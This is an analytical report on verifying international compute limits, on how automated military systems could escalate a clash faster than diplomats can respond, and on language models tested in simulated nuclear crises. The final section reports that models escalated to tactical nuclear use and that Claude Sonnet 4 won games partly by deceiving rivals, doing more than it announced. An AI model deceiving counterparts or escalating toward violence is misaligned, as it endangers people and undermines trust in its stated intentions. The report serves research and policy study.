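
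## What rivals can verify about each other's computing power

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other side has a good enough chance of catching it, and that chance depends on what an agreement limits. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in hours and run in another country. Computing power is easier to track because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. They draw electricity whenever they work, and nearly all of that electricity leaves the building as heat.

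In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and checking what known chips are doing. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI comes to need less computing power, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

### Following chips from the factory

Sales records already show who owns most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to specific companies. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller firms and unknown buyers hold the remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify the owners of most of these, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggling accounts for some of the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 3 percent of the world's compute into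 China by the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

New chips would be easier to follow. Inspectors could record each one at the factory and check that it reached a registered data centre, so they might discover a diverted shipment within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible for now. But no international tracking system exists, and one would have to cover SMIC's plants in China as well as TSMC's. Inspectors at SMIC would learn how well Chinese chipmaking was going, which Beijing has strong reason to hide from a government trying to hold it back. Even a perfect register would show only where a chip is, and its user may be renting it from another continent.

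### Satellites and electricity meters

Rivals can use satellites to find each other's large data centres without permission, because the cooling equipment is visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to identify. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the sample was small. Large sites take about two years to build, so satellites can give a year or more of warning, but they show little of what happens inside.

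Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without registration, draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is as much as 20 American homes use, and it continues all night, when most businesses use far less. Utilities have found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, in a search for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, where growers were stealing electricity on a large scale, the utility cut the theft by over 80 percent by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded.

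The technology is mature, and a suspicious electrical load could stand out within a month or two. Hourly readings would also reveal much about how factories and other businesses operate. Parshall's assumption that inspectors can trust the meters is a bigger problem. It is reasonable for a government looking for a rogue company on its own territory, but a government hiding its own cluster could have the utility falsify the readings.

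Power use can also show what a known data centre is doing. Training draws power in a regular rhythm, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham used to tell it apart from answering users' requests in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector weakened only when the real work in each training step was varied.

### Inspectors, devices and insiders

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips and ask the operator to repeat part of a training run to check the reported result. This needs little new technology, and inspectors would discover missing chips at their next visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from military bases to limit what secrets inspectors could learn. It also recommends separating them from other kinds of computing, because other workloads would make power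 readings harder to interpret. It estimates that governments could arrange this in one to two years. Visits to declared sites won't reveal undeclared ones, which inspectors could look for only if the agreement also let them choose other places to visit.

Devices could monitor computing between inspectors' visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips that would log their activity, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that would check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. In principle, these could reveal a forbidden training run within days. They could also expose the operator's models, so sealed equipment would analyse the data and report only whether the operator had complied. Baker and colleagues concluded that a determined state could probably get around such devices until researchers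 had made substantial progress.

Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would not require a processor that both sides trust. Finding undeclared sites would require other methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), which has American, Chinese and British co-authors, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing testing.

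The most ambitious devices could enforce rules as well as report violations. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" would place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to verify what the chip had done and block work that broke agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could trust such a device. Each might fear a hidden flaw in the other's design, much as people have suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. One answer is to use two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if the processors disagree.

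Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), but only about a 1 percent chance if there were ten. Ten chips are far too few to train a leading model, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal such a model. The millions of chips already in use have no such processor, so inspectors would have to track them in other ways.

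Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Whistleblowers can reveal intentions and hidden sites as well as hardware, though an official reporting channel could also leak commercial or military secrets. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 50 insiders had a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk would be 39 percent. If fear of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one would talk would fall to 5 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore presumably a better safeguard against cheating by the United States than by China.

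### A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose a government secretly assembles 20,000 H100s. By Parshall's figures, each needs about 1 kilowatt, including the rest of the server, and cooling adds 60 percent, so the cluster draws 32 megawatts. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. At 40 percent of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would complete 10^26 operations in 73 days and 10^27 in two years.

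The government could put the chips in a new, dedicated building or divide them among ten industrial sites, with about 2,000 chips and 3.2 megawatts of power at each.

| Method | One new building | Ten industrial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past chip sales | Probably no | Probably no |
| Tracking of new chips from the factory | Within weeks, if the chips are new | Within weeks, if the chips are new |
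| Satellites | Probably, during construction | Probably no |
| Electricity records | On connection, if the utility is honest | Probably no |
| Devices at declared data centres | No | No |
| Random inspections | Hardly needed | Depends on the number of visits |
| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, but more people know |

Past sales records would not help much in detecting a cluster of 20,000 chips, because that is less than half a percent of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a known company. Epoch's median estimate is that enough compute has been smuggled to fill 33 such clusters.

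Parshall assumes that an industrial site must use at least five times as much power as the chips hidden in it, or the extra load would be obvious. Only about fifty American industrial sites could hide all 20,000 chips, and inspectors could visit every one of them within months. Fewer than a thousand could hide a tenth of the chips. If ten of those sites held hidden chips, 90 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years.

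But the training run takes only 73 days, during which inspectors would make 18 visits and have about a 23 percent chance of finding a site. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would need to work at a rate of 900 visits a year. That would be easy enough at home, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But at New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, the chance of finding the cluster during the run would be about 5 percent.

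These calculations assume that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they visit the right site. They also use American data, and China probably has more places to hide a cluster because it has more heavy industry.

### What a count of chips misses

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The hidden cluster could therefore train a comparable model in less than 73 days if its owner's methods were as good as Anthropic's.

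Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals for international agreements that would cap the computation used to train a model, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The 10^27 caps would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, though both proposals would require a licence from 10^25. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25.

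Lower thresholds are much harder to enforce. Parshall assumes that algorithms now become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a model that takes the hidden cluster 73 days to train today would take 24 days after a year and 8 days after two. The cluster's owner could instead use fewer chips. Training a model with 10^25 operations over two years would require only 13 groups of 16 chips, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 random visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding one of those groups.

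The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on monitoring every cluster big enough to be dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) asks whether Anthropic's figures mean that smaller, unmonitored clusters are already dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and that the strongest probably used more than 10^26. The answer also depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows. Nesov is right that the figures do not make compute limits useless, but they mean a limit would have to be lowered regularly.

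A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. A government with a capable model can run it to plan cyberattacks or do AI research without training anything new. A count of chips doesn't show whether a hospital or an army is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes a demand-based estimate of 45,000 H100-equivalents for Chinese surveillance, military and industrial systems combined. It describes this as its least reliable figure, because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace".

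### Limits on total capacity and on research

A limit on each country's total number of chips would avoid some of these problems. Inspectors would not need to decide where one training run ended and another began, and the limit would restrict running models as well as training them. It would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if a company kept all its research labour but only a tenth of its research compute, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former rate. A tenfold increase in labour would more than make up for this, and AI could supply that labour. But AI systems doing research also need chips, so a limit on total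 computing capacity would restrict both this labour and research compute. The exponents are only one modeller's estimate.

Such a limit would also reduce the compute available to hospitals and ordinary businesses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use all their compute, and independent auditors would check these disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They see that year as time to prepare stronger measures.

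Companies would have a strong motive to relabel their research, so Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases towards the limit (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting would not withstand determined cheating, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic has already published a breakdown of its compute and planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

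That could work within one country, but auditors from a rival state would see a laboratory's research plans. For the United States and China, a limit on total computing capacity is probably easier to verify. It would limit how many chips an army could have, though it would not show what the army was doing with them.

### How likely detection is today

A rival would probably have a more than 90 percent chance of noticing an undisguised data centre above 10 megawatts, usually before it opened. Sensors might reveal cheating inside a declared data centre within days, but until both governments accept them, detection would depend mostly on spies and whistleblowers.

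Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s. Past searches for secret nuclear sites are a rough guide to how long finding a hidden cluster could take. Israel and the United States identified Syria's secret reactor in 2007, about six years after work began, and Western governments exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, after about three. These delays correspond to a 17 to 33 percent chance of detection per year, though that range leaves out any sites that nobody found. Eighteen random inspections a year would give a 23 percent yearly chance of detecting the ten-site cluster, which falls in the same range. A reasonable guess for a well-hidden cluster is therefore a 15 to 35 percent chance of detection per year.

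If the rival punished half of the violations it detected, a cheat would face about an 8 to 18 percent chance each year of being detected and punished. In the earlier example of a repeated game, deterrence required a chance of 11 percent for the small prize and 33 percent for the large one. The threat of punishment might therefore deter cheating for the small prize, but it would not for the large one. Gan's model is no more encouraging, since it also requires detection before the follower catches up. Detection after ten months would be soon enough if the cheating began at the start of a pause, but too late if it began a year in.

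With 90 random inspections a year instead of 18, the chance of finding the ten-site cluster within a year would rise from 23 to about 75 percent. That would be enough to deter cheating even for the large prize, if the rival punished half of the violations it found. But the inspectors would be visiting refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and a government that feared war might not want its rival to see them up close.

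## How automated military systems can escalate faster than diplomats can respond

Trade, treaties and threats of retaliation all work by influencing leaders, who need time to find out what the other side has done and decide whether hitting back is worth the consequences. Military software can cut that time from hours to seconds. If both sides rely on it, a clash could grow into a battle before either government has decided to fight one.

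### One decision, from sensor to strike

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Suppose an American destroyer is escorting a Philippine supply ship to a disputed reef in the South China Sea when its radar picks up a small, fast object 30 kilometres away. If the object is a missile flying at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 100 seconds.

Errors can start at the sensor. Radar can pick up a decoy or a flock of birds, and an enemy can jam it or hack the network that carries its data.

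Software then assesses the object by comparing its speed, height and radar reflection with stored examples. This might take a second, where an operator would need half a minute. But the examples may not include the newest Chinese drone, and even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes only 1 percent of harmless objects for attacks. If one object in 10,000 is really an attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. If a crisis raises the share to one in 100, half of the alarms will be real. The radar picture could look the same in both cases, so whoever decides must also estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm, which is mostly a political judgement.

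Next, a decision-support system recommends shooting the object down, and perhaps hitting whatever launched it. But the Chinese commander may have sent a drone close to the ship as a warning, expecting the Americans to recognise it as one. The RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For instance, a pause in firing could mean that the other side is offering to stop or just reloading.

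The officer who must approve the recommendation now has perhaps a minute. Most people would lean towards approving, because wrongly rejecting it could kill her shipmates, while wrongly approving it would destroy a Chinese drone. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop checking its conclusions, makes approval even more likely. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the software mistook the planes for missiles and the crews did not stop it. An officer who has approved a hundred good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next to be bad, so her approval is a formality even if the rules still require it.

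The ship fires. The same network could also pass the drone's launch site to another unit, whose software recommends a strike there. Chinese sensors would detect that strike, starting a second kill chain.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw the word "Launch" appear on a screen, according to a World Economic Forum article (2018). The warning satellites had reported an American missile, and soon reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he had little faith in the new satellite system. It had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

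An automatic link would have passed the warning on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation. It might also have waited, because ground radar would have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming. The incident is good evidence that a person can catch an error with knowledge the machine lacks, in this case about how a nuclear war would probably begin. But it is a single case, and another officer might have believed the warning.

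No duty officer could have caught the error in VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that Soviet officials gave it selective data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN did this without being able to launch weapons, and Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, argue that AI could also influence escalation purely by advising people. Some of that advice may soon come from language models, whose behaviour researchers have begun to test in simulated crises.

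### When each system answers the other

Two automated systems can escalate a conflict even if neither makes an obvious mistake. If each responds to the other's last move with 1.2 times as much force, the force grows about 237-fold (1.2^30) over 30 moves. That takes five minutes at ten seconds a move, but seven and a half days at six hours a move, which is long enough for leaders to speak several times and for foreign ministers to meet.

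If each side instead answered with 0.8 times the force it received, the exchange would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after 30 moves, and high speed would only end it sooner. When each response is stronger than the last, speed determines whether anyone has time to stop the exchange.

The two sides need not follow the same rule. If one answers with 1.5 times the force and the other with 0.8, each pair of moves multiplies the force by 1.2, and 30 moves multiply it by about 15. If the milder side instead answers with 0.6, each pair multiplies the force by 0.9, and 30 moves shrink it to about a fifth of its original level. One state can therefore contain a clash by itself if it is willing to take more damage than it inflicts. A commander might choose to do that for political reasons, but software built to win the engagement would not.

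Attacks can escalate even if neither government intends it. If both governments order exactly proportionate replies, but each side's sensors overestimate every blow by 20 percent, the multiplier is again 1.2. Each government would believe that the other was escalating.

The figure of 237 is not a forecast of a battle, because real forces run out of missiles and commanders can change the rules partway through, but it does show how little a slow supervisor can do. If each move takes ten seconds, an officer who needs two minutes to notice the problem and switch the system off will miss twelve moves, during which the force grows about ninefold. Two rules that look safe separately may be dangerous together, and testing beforehand can only partly guard against this because each side keeps its own rule secret and can test its software only against a guess about the other's.

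### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of programs interacting badly is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and caused the sell program to sell more. In the simplest version of this loop, selling grows if each contract changes hands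 more than about eleven times in a minute, because 9 percent of eleven trades is roughly one new sale. In fourteen seconds near the end, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

By 2:45 the waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to the exchange's Senate testimony (Duffy, 2010). It rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

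Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so someone who inspected their programs one at a time for a fault would probably not have found one.

The crash is strong evidence that interacting programs can, within minutes, produce a result that almost nobody wants. It is weaker evidence of how a military clash would end. The futures exchange could stop every E-mini trader at once under rules they had all accepted, but nobody can pause the American and Chinese navies or cancel a missile strike afterwards. However, a navy has far more reason than a trading firm to program restraint, and a crisis has fewer participants than a stock market.

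Prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They charged him with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push prices down. A third country or a terrorist group could similarly try to feed false signals to military systems. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had this ability launched a nuclear attack.

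### RAND's wargame

Wong and colleagues ran a wargame to find out whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as quickly. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Yuna Wong said the machines had escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage.

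The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they signaled resolve by letting the machines act more freely, which also made the machines harder to hold back. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. That was no longer possible once the fighting killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game" from then on.

This was one exploratory game, and the designers gave every side autonomous systems to see what would happen, so it can't show how likely such escalation is. The players also risked nothing, and real commanders might have intervened sooner. Still, the use of autonomy as a signal is worth taking seriously, because the players came up with it themselves and it makes sense from their position.

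### Why a state might automate retaliation

The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader's threat of nuclear war can be hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation on the leader's own country. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine could make the threat more believable, because it would take the consequences into account only if someone had programmed it to.

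In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still made the final decision.

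Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate even if they were killed, which gave them less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning like the one in 1983. But they kept it secret, and a commitment to retaliate can only influence an adversary who knows about it, so Perimeter could do little to make Soviet threats more believable in Washington.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test the effect of an openly announced system. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin threatened a nuclear response and kept the decision for himself. In the other, an AI system would automatically launch nuclear weapons if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British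 and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 11 to 20 percent. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

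The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, is the most relevant because leaders and legislators would have to make the decision. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

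The advantage of automating is therefore modest where it matters most, and the experiments probably overstate it. Participants were told that the machine was on, but a real government would have to convince its rival of that and also that nobody could override the machine.

A state that automates retaliation also risks launching by mistake. If the system has a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years is 18 percent. And if both rivals commit to automatic retaliation, neither can back down to avoid a war.

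Even a slow weapon can be impossible to recall. Geist and Lohn describe Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia now calls Poseidon. After an American first strike, it would travel from the Arctic to the American coast at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, avoiding defences by itself. The journey would take around three days, giving diplomats plenty of time to talk, but radio works badly underwater, so they might be unable to recall the drone.

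### What armed forces use now

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its long-term funding.

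*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. Fourteen officers working around the clock could still have spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and planners had presumably chosen many of them before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that targets went unchecked. Assessing the review would require knowing how much time each reviewer had and how often reviewers rejected a target, and the Pentagon has published neither figure.

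Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that commanders use such systems to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

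There is little evidence that Maven makes strikes more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after its introduction. The increase could have had other causes, such as a change in the kind of targets. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a deadly strike on a school in Minab also raised doubts about AI targeting in Iran. But a wrong strike alone does not show whether software or a person made the mistake.

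The war also does not show that software causes inadvertent escalation, because Washington started it deliberately and Iran had no known equivalent of Maven. No two great powers have yet fought a war in which both sides used such systems.

The United States is preparing to rely more on automated military systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is due to start work in late 2027 and will advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).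 Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for preparing the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Outsiders know less about China's programmes. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in American military networks and direct strikes against them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. None of this shows how much authority a Chinese commander would give to software in a crisis, and China has not fought a major war since 1979 in which outsiders could have observed this.

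China warned in an official paper in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover the conventional systems that would probably encounter each other first.

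### The case that automation can slow a crisis

Automation can also give commanders more time. If a patrol drone had spotted the incoming missile 300 kilometres from the destroyer instead of 30, the crew would have had nearly 17 minutes instead of 100 seconds. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI could also make nuclear early warning more accurate, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. But such a system would have almost no real data on nuclear attacks to learn from.

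People make fatal errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Better software, or more trust in the software they had, might have saved the passengers.

Uncrewed forces can also make a clash less serious, because a government can lose a drone without losing any people. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that about 150 expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to call off the strike if Iran had killed a crew.

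*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risk of nuclear war may depend less on AI than on whether each side can still retaliate after an attack, and that automation bias will probably decline as people gain experience with AI. A government that is sure its submarines will survive has little reason to respond within minutes. This suggests that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war between governments that are at peace and feel secure. The argument is less reassuring once a clash has started at sea. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which reviews the fear of "flash wars", notes that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation at the tactical level.

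Whether automation slows a crisis therefore depends largely on what commanders do with the time it saves. They could use that time to check a warning and telephone the other side. In Iran they used it to strike more targets. That was natural in a war they had decided to fight, but the same habit would be dangerous in a crisis with China.

Drones limit escalation only while they fight other drones. Breaking Defense notes in an account of a wargame set in the South China Sea that remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive. An operator may therefore misjudge how close a drone has come to a crewed ship. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. In a crisis over Taiwan, drones would operate among ships carrying hundreds or thousands of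 sailors.

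## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Software such as Maven picks out targets, but a government in a crisis must also decide whether to attack, wait or talk. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose, can advise on that decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model could still draft the options or predict the rival's response. Several groups of researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do.

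### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a 14-day crisis among eight countries. In each run, one model made the decisions for all eight, choosing every day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each run began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no initial event. All five models tested escalated, even when there was no initial event, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

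GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated least. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. This suggests that RLHF, already a standard part of training, makes models more restrained, though a single model without it is weak evidence.

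The simulation had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

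*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two imaginary nuclear superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

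On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The models saw descriptions of 30 options but not the numbers Payne assigned to the options, which ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At 125, a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450, it makes a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and at 850, it threatens to destroy cities.

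The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead in territory won the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10 percent, ten such moves give a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

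| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that roughly matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won against the other two models | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Claude won most often, partly by misleading its rivals. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once it escalated to the nuclear level, it usually did more than it had announced, and its rivals never adjusted.

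In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest choice any model made, in about 7 percent of moves, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain much of it. A concession would normally have meant losing territory, and in one scenario the prompt included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. It is still odd that no model tried even a small gesture to see how the other side would respond.

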